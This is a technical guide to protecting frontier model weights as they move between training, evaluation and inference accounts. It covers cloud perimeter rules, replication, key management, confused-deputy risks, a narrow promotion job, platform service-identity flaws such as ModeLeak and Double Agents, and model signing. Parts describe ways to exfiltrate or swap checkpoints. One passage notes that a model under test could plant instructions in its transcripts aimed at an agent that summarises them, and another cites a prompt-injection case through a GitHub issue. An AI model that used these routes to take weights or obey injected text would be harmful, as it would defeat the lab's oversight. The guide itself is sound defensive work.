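Ingress and egress rules are narrower because they can specify the identity, service, operation and project. Google Cloud's *Ingress and egress rules* notes that "ingress" and "egress" refer to the direction of the request, but the data may travel the other way. When a program in evaluation downloads a checkpoint, the weights leave training, but the request enters training's perimeter and counts as ingress. An administrator who blocks all egress from training but allows ingress could still leave every checkpoint open to download.

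A push between two perimeters needs three rules:

- an egress rule at training's perimeter, for access to the evaluation bucket
- an ingress rule at evaluation's perimeter, for the copying program
- an egress rule at evaluation's perimeter, for access to the training bucket

Training's perimeter has no ingress rule in this arrangement, so a program in evaluation can't send requests to the training bucket.

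These rules identify resources by project, so they can't separate the 3 approved checkpoints from 397 others in the same project. The lab has to either restrict access with bucket permissions or give the approved checkpoints their own project. It also needs to limit which identities the rules allow. A sample in Google Cloud's *Secure data exchange with ingress and egress rules* allows only one operation, reading stored files, in one project, but it allows this for any identity. Choosing "any service account" is hardly better, because that includes service accounts from other organisations.

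### Azure: a policy on both sides

Azure's object replication copies files between storage accounts. Despite the name, a storage account is a store inside a subscription, and its containers are equivalent to buckets. Microsoft requires a replication policy with the same ID on the source and the destination, so neither side can start copying alone.

In one procedure in Microsoft's setup guide, the receiving side creates the replication policy, including its filter, and gives it to the source side as a file to upload. An intruder who controls the evaluation account could remove the prefix from the filter, and the change would take effect if the training administrator uploaded the file without checking it. The file can also set how far back to copy, so the intruder could use it to start a backfill, which in S3 takes a separate job. In the example lab, these two changes could increase the number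 of checkpoints copied from 3 to 400. The training side should write the policy, or at least check every field.

While the replication policy is active, Azure rejects all other writes to the destination container. Someone with a stolen credential that only allows writing files therefore can't replace a model there, although an intruder who controls the whole account can delete the policy first.

Azure also has a setting for replication between tenants. A tenant is an organisation's own directory of users and programs in Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft, cross-tenant replication is off by default for storage accounts created after 15 December 2023, but older accounts allow it unless somebody has turned it off. The setup guide still describes it as allowed by default, which is true only of older accounts. A lab with an older training store should check the setting.

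Turning off cross-tenant replication prevents a thief from replicating checkpoints to their own tenant. It has no effect between two subscriptions in the same tenant, so it doesn't limit what evaluation can receive from training. It also offers little protection against an intruder who can change the setting, because the built-in roles that allow this also give access to the storage account's keys and therefore to all its data.

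### One shared key or two

Encryption can limit the damage from a faulty bucket policy because a reader needs permission to use the key as well as to read the file. How much it helps depends on whether the accounts share a key.

The training account can encrypt all its checkpoints with one key and let the receiving account decrypt with that same key, as in AWS's registry samples. Alternatively, S3 can re-encrypt the checkpoint during replication, decrypting it with the training key and encrypting the copy with a different key. The receiving account then gets access only to the second key.

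The table gives the number of checkpoints that an intruder in evaluation can decrypt in the example lab.

| Situation | Shared key | Separate key for copies |
|---|---|---|
| All permissions and filters are correct | 3 | 3 |
| The training bucket's policy lets evaluation read every file by mistake | 400 | 3 |
| The replication filter is empty, and the role can read the whole bucket | 400 | 400 |

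A separate training key protects the other 397 files if the bucket policy mistakenly lets an intruder read them, because S3 can't decrypt them for anyone who lacks permission to use that key. It doesn't protect files that the replication rule's filter selects by mistake, because S3 re-encrypts the copies with a key the intruder can use.

S3 also accepts keys that the customer sends with each request and AWS does not keep. It replicates files encrypted this way without extra key permissions, but a reader has to supply the original key. If every checkpoint had its own key, a replication rule with an empty filter would still copy 400 files, but evaluation could open only the 3 whose keys it had. However, the receiving account has to hold the keys themselves, which an intruder can copy and the lab can't revoke. Azure doesn't replicate files encrypted with customer-supplied keys.

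### Withdrawing a copy by its key

A lab may want to withdraw a checkpoint after releasing it, for example because it has found a dangerous flaw. Deleting the original leaves the copy in place, but the lab can disable the copy's encryption key. S3 can then no longer decrypt the copy, so any attempt to load it from the bucket will fail.

Disabling the key does not stop machines that have already loaded the model, because the weights in their memory are no longer encrypted with it. It also has no effect on unencrypted copies saved elsewhere. S3 decrypts a file before delivering it, so an intruder who has downloaded a checkpoint once can keep using it. Rekeying, discussed under package caches with OpenAI's example, has the same limit. A lab can reduce the number of machines that hold decrypted weights by releasing keys only to attested hardware, as described under sealed loading.

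The lab also has to control the key. If the receiving account owns it, an intruder who takes over that account can re-enable the key after the lab disables it. AWS's instructions for copying between accounts call for a customer-managed key "for the destination account", which suits a release account. S3 replicates the approved checkpoints to the release account under a key the release account owns, and the receiving accounts get permission only to decrypt. The lab can then disable the key even if an intruder controls both the evaluation and inference accounts.

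If one key encrypts all three approved checkpoints, disabling it to withdraw one also stops inference machines from loading the other two. An S3 replication rule specifies a single key for its copies, so giving each checkpoint its own key requires a separate rule for each, filtered to that checkpoint's folder.

Separate rules also let the lab turn replication off between promotions, by creating a rule for one checkpoint, waiting for S3 to finish the copy, and deleting the rule. But this requires editing the replication settings for every promotion, and the same permission could be used to send checkpoints to a thief's bucket. A small, reviewed program on the training side should hold that permission and be able to choose only the lab's own release account as a destination.

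## Pipeline roles and platform identities

However a lab moves its checkpoints, the copying runs under some identity, such as a promotion role. That identity is the most valuable one on the path because a thief needs to both read the training storage and write outside the training account, and the promotion role can do both. In the example lab, a researcher's role might be able to read all 400 checkpoints but have no permission to send them anywhere, while a role in the evaluation account might be able to send files out but read only the 3 released checkpoints.

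The promotion role's normal transfers look a lot like theft. A monitoring system could raise an alert if a training job suddenly sent 2 TB to another account, but the promotion role sends that much at every release, so the amount of data doesn't reveal misuse. An intruder could also use the role to deliver altered weights, which might then reach users.

The intruder may not even need the role's credentials. Sometimes it is enough to send a request to the program that has them.

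### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a privileged program that, at a caller's request, uses its own permissions to do something the caller could not. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

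The compiler had permissions from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence to write in the directory, and it had no way to specify which it was using. Hardy explains that checking for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, while banning writes to the whole directory would block users with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between the two sources, but some applications soon needed more than two.

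Hardy's own solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. With capabilities, users can't direct the compiler to a file they have no right to change, because they have no reference to pass on.

Cloud platforms mostly work with names and separate permissions, as Tymshare's system did. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes a common case in which a monitoring company has a role in each customer's account. A dishonest customer gives the company the address of another customer's role, and the company's software opens the wrong account. To prevent this, the company assigns each customer an external ID and includes it whenever it takes on a role for that customer. Each role's trust policy accepts only the ID of the customer who owns the role. A lab should use the same protection if an outside evaluator who works for several labs fetches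 checkpoints through a role.

The other case involves AWS's own services. If a bucket's policy accepts files from AWS's logging service without further conditions, a stranger who knows the bucket's name can configure the service in their own account to write there. AWS recommends adding a condition that specifies the account, resource or organisation on whose behalf the service is acting.

These conditions block outsiders, but they don't stop an intruder in the lab's own evaluation account from requesting the wrong checkpoint, because that account is a legitimate caller with the right ID and organisation.

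### AWS's sample copy function

The push pattern relies on a small program that copies a model and registers it. AWS publishes sample code for this program, which takes six inputs from its caller: the source bucket, the path of the model file, the destination bucket, the container image, the registry group and the approval status.

The code doesn't check these inputs or whether the training account's registry shows the model as approved. Only the permissions of the roles it uses limit what it will do, and AWS leaves the details of the copying role to the reader. If that role can read the whole training bucket, a caller whose only permission is to start the program can have it copy any of the 400 checkpoints. If the role can also write to buckets outside the lab, the caller can have the program send the copy to their own bucket.

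The image may be the most dangerous input. A caller could register a genuine model with their own image and mark the entry as approved. If the hub deploys approved models automatically, the caller's program would run on the production machines.

In AWS's design, this program runs in the account where data scientists train models, so an intruder in the evaluation account can't start it. The problem arises if the lab lets other accounts start it, for instance so that evaluators can fetch checkpoints without waiting for a colleague. Evaluators can't access the training bucket themselves, but they would then choose which file the program fetches from it.

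AWS's pull pattern can have a similar weakness. The hub takes the model's details from a training account's event, and its role may be able to read model files from several training accounts. If one account registers a version with a file address in another account's bucket, the hub could fetch a file the first account has no permission to read. The hub should check that the bucket belongs to the account that sent the event.

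### What comes back from the receiving side

Weights go from training to evaluation, but evaluators also have to send information back. The training team needs the test scores, the release pipeline needs the pass or fail result, and evaluators sometimes request another checkpoint for comparison. None of this requires access to the training bucket. But if a program in the training account acts on these messages automatically, whoever controls the evaluation account can influence a privileged job.

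If the lab's pipeline sends evaluation the next candidate whenever the previous one fails, an intruder in evaluation can obtain more checkpoints by reporting a failure every time. In the example lab, with 3 checkpoints already released and an hour for each copy, 397 false failures would bring in the remaining checkpoints in about 17 days. No individual copy would look unusual, because the pipeline would be working as designed. False high scores can also move a bad model into production.

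An approval event, the message that a model has passed its tests, can directly start the next copy. AWS's sample for the pull pattern uses events this way, though they travel from training to the hub. Its policy lets the whole sending account perform every action on the hub's event channel, although forwarding events requires only permission to send them. A lab that copied this policy for the return path would give the evaluation account the same broad rights over an event channel in the training account. Even with a narrower policy, an intruder who controls the evaluation account can send a false approval through the normal process. The event should therefore only notify training that a result is available, and the job that releases weights should check for the approval in a record that evaluation can't change.

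A request for another checkpoint resembles Hardy's case most closely, because the caller names a file and a program with more permissions opens it. Evaluators can have good reasons to ask, such as finding out when in training a behaviour first appeared. But the request should go to a person, who can compare it with the planned tests.

Free text carries an additional risk if an AI agent reads it. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes how researchers gained editor access to a Google Cloud project through an AI tool that processed a public GitHub issue. Outsiders can write such issues, and this one contained hidden instructions. Evaluation reports often include transcripts written by the model under test. If an agent with access to training storage summarises those reports, the model can include instructions to that agent in its transcripts.

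It is safer for the evaluation account to write results to its own bucket in a fixed format, such as a list of test names and numbers. A program in the training account can then read them under a role that has no access to checkpoints and can't start a promotion. Researchers can still use the results to decide what to release, and nothing happens to the weights before they decide.

### A narrow promotion job

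The job that releases weights can be built so that its caller has almost nothing to choose. Its only input is a digest, a short fingerprint of the checkpoint file. A promotion would run like this:

1. Someone proposes a checkpoint for release. A program on the training side computes its digest and adds the digest and the file's location to a release list. Neither the receiving accounts nor ordinary training jobs can edit this list.
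2. Two other people approve the entry, and their approval has an expiry date.
3. A person or pipeline starts the job with the digest. The job rejects anything else, such as a path or a bucket name.
4. A separate program looks up the digest. If the entry has two current approvals, it issues credentials that last an hour and allow the job to read that one file and write one new file in the release account's holding area.
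5. The job copies the file. The destination is part of its configuration, so the caller can't change it.
6. A program in the release account computes the digest of the file that arrived. It moves the file to the receivers' folder only if the digest matches the approved one.

The check in step 6 matters because somebody could replace the file between the approval and the copy. If the list contained only the file's location, the job would deliver the replacement.

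The program in step 4 checks the approvals so that the copying job needs no permanent access to the training bucket. But this program can grant access to any checkpoint, so it needs at least as much protection as the promotion role did. It is easier to defend because it only reads a list and issues credentials, and never handles the 2 TB files or messages from evaluation.

The table compares this job with AWS's sample function.

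| Choice | AWS's sample function | Narrow job |
|---|---|---|
| Which file to copy | Caller gives a bucket and a path | Caller gives a digest, and the release list gives the location |
| Where to copy it | Caller | Fixed in the job's configuration |
| Which container image runs the model | Caller | Not part of the job; the receiving side uses its own reviewed image |
| Which registry group gets the entry | Caller | Fixed in the job's configuration |
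| Whether the model counts as approved | Caller | Two people, recorded in the release list |

Suppose an intruder in the evaluation account can start the narrow job with any input. In the example lab, they can obtain only the 3 approved checkpoints, which the evaluation account already has. Knowing the digest of a fourth doesn't help, because the release list has no approved entry for it. Each entry combines a file's identity with permission to release it, much as Hardy's capabilities do. The intruder could still waste money by copying the same file repeatedly, so the job should stop if the release account already has the file.

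Requiring two approvers protects against a dishonest employee and against the theft of one employee's login. If an intruder has a 1% chance of controlling any given approver's account during a year, the chance of controlling two specific approvers' accounts is 0.01%, but only if the two break-ins are independent. They often won't be, because both employees probably log in through the same company system, and an intruder who controls that system can act as either of them. Separate hardware keys make the two approvals more independent.

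The two people also need to know what they are approving. They can't recognize a checkpoint by its digest, so the approval page has to show the model's name, its training run and the reason for the release. An intruder who can change that page could get them to approve the wrong checkpoint.

Anyone who can change the code of the job or the issuing program can bypass all these checks. Changes to that code therefore need two approvals too, as do changes to the release list's permissions.

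The procedure is practical for a lab that promotes one checkpoint a month. Evaluators who study how a model changes during training may need 20 checkpoints at once, and approving each one separately would probably become a formality. The two approvers can instead approve all 20 digests together. In the example lab, a batch this size would add 40 TB to what an intruder in evaluation could steal, but someone would have decided to accept that risk.

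### Identities that the platform supplies

The lab sets the permissions of its promotion job, but it may not have set those of the programs that train, test and run the models. A cloud platform runs a customer's job or model under a service identity, often with permissions that the platform chose. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* explains that a training job or deployed model on Google's AI platform acts under its own identity rather than its creator's. By default, this identity is one of Google's service agents, whose permissions can include reading every storage bucket in the project.

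This can make the platform a confused deputy. A user who has no access to a bucket may still have permission to start a job whose service identity can read it. Code hidden in a model gets the same access when somebody deploys the model.

### ModeLeak

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated both problems in Google's Vertex AI in November 2024. Its report *ModeLeak* describes two vulnerabilities that the team tested in its own environment.

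One involved custom jobs, which run a customer's own code to train or tune a model. The job ran in a tenant project, which Google manages for the customer, but its service identity had permissions in the customer's own project. The researchers supplied a container image that gave them control of the running job. They found that the job's identity could list all the project's service accounts, read every table in BigQuery (Google's data warehouse), and create, read, change and delete files in every storage bucket. A user needed only permission to create custom jobs to get this access. If a lab kept its checkpoints in the same project, such a user could have read or replaced all of them.

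The researchers exploited the other vulnerability with a malicious model. They altered a model's container image, then imported the model into the registry and deployed it, as an employee might do with a model from a public repository. This gave them control of the machine that ran it. The machine's service identity had read-only access across the tenant project where Google ran the customer's deployed models.

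Read access was enough to steal the models. The researchers downloaded the container images of all the deployed models in the project, including other teams' models. They then found storage buckets containing the model files. For fine-tuned language models, the buckets held adapters, the additional weights that fine-tuning produces. Google's console had disabled the export button for these models, but the researchers could copy the adapter files directly from storage.

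An adapter isn't a complete language model, and Unit 42 doesn't report obtaining the weights of Google's underlying models. A customer that deployed its own complete model would have had more to lose, because the researchers also obtained the full files of the ordinary machine-learning models in the project.

Google fixed both vulnerabilities, as the news site SC Media also reported. Unit 42 advised organisations to let very few people deploy models in projects that contain sensitive ones and to keep test environments separate from production.

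### Broad permissions after the fixes

The fixes didn't end the use of broad default permissions. In January 2026, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), from the security company XM Cyber, reported another way to reach the service identity used for custom code, this time through Ray, a tool for spreading AI work across many machines. A user with the platform's read-only "Viewer" role could open a command line with full control of a Ray cluster's main machine and then act under that machine's service identity, which could read and write the project's storage.

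The role attached to that identity also included permission to obtain credentials for other service accounts, but a limit on the token blocked this in the researchers' tests. Google told them that the service was "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was necessary.

In its description of the service agent for custom code, Google Cloud now calls the permission to create custom jobs "highly privileged" and warns that it "effectively grants editor-level access" to other services in the project, such as storage. A lab that uses the default identity should therefore assume that anyone who can start a custom job can also read and replace every checkpoint in that project.

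### Double Agents

Unit 42 studied the platform again in 2026 in *Double Agents*, this time looking at AI agents instead of models. The researchers built an agent with Google's development kit and deployed it in Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that hosts agents. They gave it a tool designed to obtain the credentials of the agent's service identity, then used those credentials to find out what the identity could reach.

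The identity could list every storage bucket in the customer's project and read every file in them. Unit 42 doesn't report taking any model weights in this study, but the identity could have read any checkpoints stored there. The main danger was theft because, unlike the custom-job identity in ModeLeak, this one had no listed permission to change or delete the customer's files.

The credentials also worked in parts of Google's own infrastructure. The researchers downloaded private container images that Google uses to run the service, and saw the names of others they hadn't known about. They found files from the agent's deployment in its tenant project, including one that referred to a restricted Google bucket. When they tried to open that bucket, Google's permissions blocked them.

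The agent's token was also broad enough in principle to cover Gmail, Google Drive and other office services, and customers couldn't edit its scope. To use those services, the agent would have needed further permissions that it did not have by default.

Google revised its documentation to explain which identities the platform uses and what they can access. It recommended that customers replace the default identity with their own service account, which they can limit to the permissions the agent needs. It also told Unit 42 that other controls prevented the service identity from altering the production images, so an intruder could not have used it to insert code into other customers' agents. SecurityWeek's *Google Addresses Vertex Security Issues After Researchers Weaponize AI Agents* gives the same account. The development kit's deployment process has changed since the study, but the customer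 still has to choose a narrower identity.

### Several models in one project

These studies are strong evidence against relying on a single project to keep models apart. In ModeLeak, one malicious model exposed all the other deployed models, even though different teams had deployed them. A separate flaw in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building chatbots, had a similar effect. According to SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026), researchers at security company Varonis found that all the agents in a project shared one environment for running custom code. An attacker who compromised one agent could overwrite files in that environment and potentially control the others. Google patched the flaw between April and June 2026.

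The fixes closed the routes that the researchers found, but models in the same project may still share service identities, storage permissions and machines. An evaluation team therefore shouldn't test an unfamiliar model in the same project as a valuable one, even if different employees have access to each.

The studies don't show whether an intruder can cross from one of a customer's projects to another. Unit 42 reached data in the customer's project, in the tenant projects that Google ran for the customer, and in Google's internal repositories, but it did not set up separate training and evaluation projects and try to move between them. Its results also concern only Google's platform.

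Google's documentation suggests that the boundary holds by default, because an administrator has to grant a service agent a role before it can use a bucket in a different project. Promoting a checkpoint to evaluation gives the lab a reason to grant that role. A role such as "Storage Object Viewer" granted on the whole training project covers every bucket there, and any model or job that runs under the same service agent in evaluation can use that access.

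The table shows what a malicious model in evaluation could read in the example lab if it gained control of a service identity with default storage permissions.

| Arrangement | Checkpoints within reach |
|---|---|
| Training and evaluation share one project | 400 |
| Separate projects, and the service identity has no access to training | 3 |
| Separate projects, and the service identity can read all storage in the training project | 400 |
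| Separate projects, and the service identity can read only the release account's bucket | 3 |

So an administrator can undo the separation with one grant. If evaluation has to fetch its own files, it is better to give read access to a dedicated service account that only the fetching program uses. After that program finishes, the model under test runs under a different identity.

### Narrower service identities

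Google also offers a more restricted identity for AI agents, which a lab has to select when creating the agent. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes an identity that belongs to a single agent and lasts as long as the agent does. By default, the agent can call models and use its own logs, sessions and memories, but it has no general permission to read the project's storage. Google Cloud adds that other identities can't impersonate an agent identity and that developers can't create long-lived keys for it.

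Google ties the agent's access tokens to the environment where the agent runs. If a thief copies a token and tries to use it from another machine, Google rejects the request. This would block an attack like the one in Double Agents, which used stolen credentials from outside the agent's environment. It doesn't stop malicious code that makes its requests from inside that environment. Developers can also turn the protection off to let agents share tokens, though Google strongly discourages this.

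Giving each agent its own identity helps only if the agents' permissions are separate too. Google lets an administrator grant a role to all the agents in a project or organisation with one command. This is convenient for harmless permissions such as writing logs. But if the role includes reading checkpoints, every agent can read them, and a break-in to any one agent exposes the same files as if the agents shared an identity.

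To guard against such mistakes, a lab can set a principal access boundary, a policy that limits which resources an identity can use regardless of its other permissions. A boundary around the evaluation project would be meant to block its agents from the training bucket even if someone later granted them access by accident. The lab should test that the boundary blocks storage reads, and only administrators outside the evaluation project should be able to change it.

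## Signing and verifying checkpoints

The narrow promotion job takes a digest as its input, so nobody can make it copy a different file. But after the copy, the checkpoint may stay in the release account for weeks, pass through a cache and end up on hundreds of inference machines. Somebody could replace it at any of these points. A digital signature lets the machine that loads the weights check that they are the ones the lab approved, without trusting the storage they passed through or contacting the training account.

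A private key creates signatures, and the matching public key can only check them. A receiving account needs only the public key, so an intruder there would not gain the ability to sign.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

A checkpoint is a folder of files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that signing each file separately would let users mix and match signed files. For example, an intruder could pair the newest weights with an older model's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid.

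OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) puts one signature on the whole folder. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer presented the format for the Open Source Security Foundation: Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, explains the procedure in more detail:

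1. **Hash.** A program reads each file and computes its digest, usually with SHA-256, a standard function that produces 32 bytes from a file of any size. For very large files, it can compute a digest for each portion.
2. **List.** The program writes a manifest, which pairs each file's path with its digest.
3. **Sign.** It puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same list always produces the same bytes, and signs it with the private key.
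4. **Store.** It saves the manifest, the signature and the material for checking them in one small file beside the model. The weights stay as they were, so the method works with any file format.
5. **Check the signature.** Before loading the model, the receiving side checks that the signature is valid and comes from an identity it trusts.
6. **Recompute and compare.** The receiving side computes the digests of the files on its own disk and compares them with the manifest. It loads the model only if they all match.

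In step 5, the trusted identity has to come from the receiver's own settings. The signature file may include a public key, but an intruder can create a new key pair, sign altered weights and include the matching public key. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the main software library for OMS, notes that verification therefore has no sensible default, and the user has to specify whom to trust.

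In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting the configuration file from a signed model made verification fail. Added files matter as much as missing ones, because Python code placed beside genuine weights could run when a program loads the model. IBM's *Signature verification*, which covers its signed Granite models, tells users to make sure no files have been added, removed or modified. A lab's loading software should refuse any file that isn't in the manifest.

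NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. IBM still describes model signing as experimental. Both companies sign models for the public to download, so their experience provides little evidence about signing weights that a lab keeps secret.

### What to sign, and when

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as possible after it is created, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) recommends checking the signature at every use, including when a model becomes the starting point for another. Checking it then protects the training account from altered weights that come back from evaluation.

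A signature from the training job shows only where a checkpoint came from. In the example lab, the job would sign all 400 checkpoints. If the inference machines accepted that signature, they would load any of the 397 that nobody had approved. The lab needs a separate release key, which it uses only after the two approvers have agreed, so that only the 3 approved checkpoints carry a release signature.

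Even a release signature doesn't show that a model is current. Suppose the lab withdraws one of the 3 checkpoints because of a dangerous flaw. The signature on that checkpoint remains valid, so an intruder who controls the storage could replace its successor with the withdrawn model. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, calls this a rollback attack and recommends that receivers check the model's name and version as well as the signer. Specifying the exact digest in the deployment settings is stricter.

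Inference teams often convert weights to lower precision to make a model cheaper to run, which changes nearly every byte and invalidates the signature. The Coalition for Secure AI calls for a new signature on each converted version. If the conversion happens in the inference account, the lab has to either put a signing key there, where an intruder could reach it, or run unsigned weights. It is better to convert the model before approval, which avoids this choice and lets the evaluators test the version that users will get.

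### Held keys and short-lived identities

A lab can sign every release with the same private key for years. If the key is in an ordinary file, a thief who copies the file can sign altered weights from anywhere. The OMS library also works with hardware devices that sign on request without releasing the key. An intruder who controls a machine connected to the device can still request signatures, but only while they have that access.

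Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models:

1. The signing program proves its identity with a token from a provider such as Google or GitHub. The identity can belong to a person or to a program, such as a Google Cloud service account.
2. A certificate authority issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key. Slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, give the certificate's lifetime as ten minutes.
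3. The program signs the model with the key, which it never uses again.
4. The signature and the certificate go into a transparency log, a record to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody can remove them.
5. The program stores the certificate with the model, along with proof that the log contains the entry. Receivers can then check the signature long after the certificate has expired.

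The log is a Merkle tree. The log's software computes a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and repeats this until one digest remains at the top. If somebody changes an old entry, the top digest changes, and auditors who kept earlier digests can detect it. To prove that an entry is in the log, the software supplies only one digest for each level of the tree, or about 20 for a log with a million entries.

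Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) points out that developers who monitor a log can learn very quickly that somebody has misused their signing identity. In a lab that releases one checkpoint a month, a second entry in the same month would stand out. But the log can't prevent a false signature, so receivers would still accept it until someone responded to the alert.

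| Method | What an intruder needs in order to sign | After the lab shuts the intruder out | Trace of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in a file | A copy of the file | Can keep signing until receivers stop trusting the key | None, if the intruder signs elsewhere |
| Key in a hardware device | Control of a machine that can use the device | Can't sign | The lab's own records of the device's use |
| Short-lived certificate | Control of the signing identity | Can't sign once the certificate expires | A log entry for every signature that receivers accept |

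The signing program needs its own identity, because a short-lived certificate is only as safe as the identity used to obtain it. If the lab signs under one of the broad service identities that cloud platforms supply by default, anyone who can start a job under that identity may be able to sign a model.

### What a public log would reveal

Anyone can read Sigstore's public log. *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* (Blauzvern and Martin-Jones, 2025) introduced a copy in Google's data warehouse that makes the entries easy to search in bulk.

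Signing an unreleased model there wouldn't expose its weights, because nobody can reconstruct 2 TB of data from a 32-byte digest. According to a post by Sigstore on privacy, many entries contain just a digest, a signature and a public key. But the log would reveal other things about the lab:

- **Who signed.** The certificate includes an email address or the name of a service account. Service account names include the name of the cloud project, which might contain a model's code name.
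- **When and how often.** If the training job signed every checkpoint, a competitor could count 400 entries and estimate when the training run started, paused and ended. If the lab signed only its releases, the competitor would see 3.
- **Which model, in retrospect.** If the signed files later become public, anyone can match them to the entry and learn how long the lab had the model before releasing it. Someone offered stolen weights could use the same comparison to confirm that they were genuine.

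Sigstore suggests several remedies. A lab can sign with an ordinary key that isn't linked to a name, although the timing remains visible. It can add a secret random value to the data before hashing so that outsiders can't match the digest to a file, but Sigstore's tools had no built-in support for this when the post appeared. It can also run a private copy of the whole system, but Sigstore warns that this takes a lot of work and that outside monitors would no longer be watching it.

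GitHub already uses the private option. Its *Artifact attestations* explains that the company signs software from private repositories with its own Sigstore instance, which has no transparency log. This keeps the projects secret but removes the record that would reveal a false signature.

A frontier lab should probably keep a private log in an account that no person or program able to sign can administer. It could regularly give the log's top digest to an outside auditor, who would learn nothing about the models but could later tell whether someone had rewritten the log. A hardware-held key is simple to manage when there is only one release a month. Kliukovkin notes that checking a Sigstore identity signature requires access to the public service, so a hardware-held key also suits closed networks.

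### The cost of hashing

Checking the signature takes a fraction of a second because the manifest is small. Reading and hashing the weights takes nearly all the time. At 1 GB/s, one machine needs about 33 minutes to hash the example lab's 2 TB checkpoint. If 64 machines each hash an equal share, the time falls to about 31 seconds.

Splitting verification across the inference machines requires a manifest with a separate digest for each portion of the checkpoint, because SHA-256 processes a file from beginning to end and a machine can't start in the middle. The OMS library supports such manifests. Each machine can then check the portion it is about to load, but none should start answering requests until all 64 checks have succeeded.

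The 1 GB/s figure assumes fast storage. Kliukovkin measured how long hashing takes on a cloud machine with a slow disk, using a 140 GB file, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model. Downloading the file took about 37 minutes. Hashing the data during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, because the processor could hash faster than the data arrived. Hashing the file after the download added 53.4%, or nearly 20 minutes, because the machine had to read the whole file back from disk. At that speed, about 118 MB/s, a separate pass over 2 TB would take 4.7 hours.

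The best time to hash a checkpoint is while copying it. In the example lab's one-hour promotion window, the data arrives at about 0.56 GB/s. A machine that can hash 1 GB/s would keep up, so the check would add almost no time to the transfer.

### Checking during delivery

Kliukovkin's study concerns KServe, an open-source platform for running models on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines. Kubernetes can check a deployment request before it starts a program. If the request specifies a container image by its digest, a security tool can verify the image's signature during this check, and Kubernetes will then fetch exactly that image. But most KServe models are stored as loose files in a bucket. A separate program downloads them after Kubernetes has accepted the request, so that program has to verify them.

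Kliukovkin has proposed such a check to the KServe community. The deployment settings would include the expected digest, the trusted signer, or both. In "enforce" mode, the model wouldn't start if the check failed for any reason. A missing signature would count as a failure, because an intruder who controls the bucket can delete the signature file. A "warn" mode would report the problem and start the model anyway. It offers no protection and is meant only for a transition period.

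The alternative is to package the model as a container image. Kliukovkin, who also wrote KServe's newer code for this, compared the time from starting a model to its first answer. The test files contained random data and a tiny working model, so the results measure delivery time but not the time a large model needs to load onto its chips.

| 140 GB model | First start on a machine | Later start on the same machine |
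|---|---|---|
| Container image, newer method | 76 minutes | 11.7 seconds |
| Files downloaded from a bucket | 39 minutes | 41 minutes |

The image takes twice as long at first because the machine writes it to disk and then unpacks it. After that, the machine keeps a copy, which affects isolation as well as speed. If inference machines download the weights at every start, the lab has to leave their read access to the bucket open all the time. With stored copies, a machine needs access only when it first receives a model, so the lab could close the permission between releases. However, an intruder who takes over the machine will find the weights on its disk.

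### Checking in GPU memory

Weights checked on disk can still be changed before they reach the GPU, the chip that runs the model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) loads the weights into the GPU's memory and computes the digest there, so it can detect changes made at any earlier point. It also works with systems that send the weights straight from storage to the GPU, bypassing the main processor.

GPUs are fast because they do thousands of small calculations at once, which doesn't suit an ordinary hash that runs from beginning to end. Sentry instead divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel and combines the results in a Merkle tree. It can also use lattice hashing, which adds the blocks' digests together:

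digest = h(block 1) + h(block 2) + … + h(block *k*), modulo *q*

Here *h* is an ordinary hash function and *q* is a fixed number that limits the size of the sum. Because the order of addition doesn't matter, the software can add each layer's digest as soon as it is ready. If one layer changes, the software can subtract that layer's old digest and add the new one without hashing the rest again. Sentry hashes each block together with its position, because otherwise an attacker could rearrange the blocks without changing the sum.

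Sentry's fastest Merkle tree version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU. The highest figure is for SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, which modern CPUs have special instructions for, it was at most about 30 times as fast on the main test GPU and 52 times as fast on a data-centre GPU. The method needed only 54 MB of extra memory for an 8.6 GB model.

That was the largest model in the tests, with 1.6 billion parameters. The example lab's model is more than 600 times larger and would have to be spread over many GPUs, a setup Gan and Ghodsi did not test. Sentry can also sign models, but it copies the private key into GPU memory, so a lab that keeps its key in a hardware device would use Sentry only to check signatures.

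Sentry's check also comes too late to stop a malicious pickle file. The loading software has to open the file before the weights can reach the GPU, and by then any hidden code has already run. Safetensors files don't have this problem.

### Checking before the file is opened

*Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a small Python library that saves each model with a manifest recording the file's digest and the versions of the software the model depends on. Before opening a model file, the library checks the file's size and digest and compares the software versions. A wrong digest stops the load, but by default a changed software version only produces a warning.

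The software versions matter because an unchanged checkpoint can behave differently with different software. In 14 tests, Modelstamp reported changes to packages that the model depended on and ignored changes to unrelated ones. A lab could use a similar comparison to detect when the inference account runs an approved model with software that the evaluators never tested, although a changed version doesn't prove that the model's answers will change.

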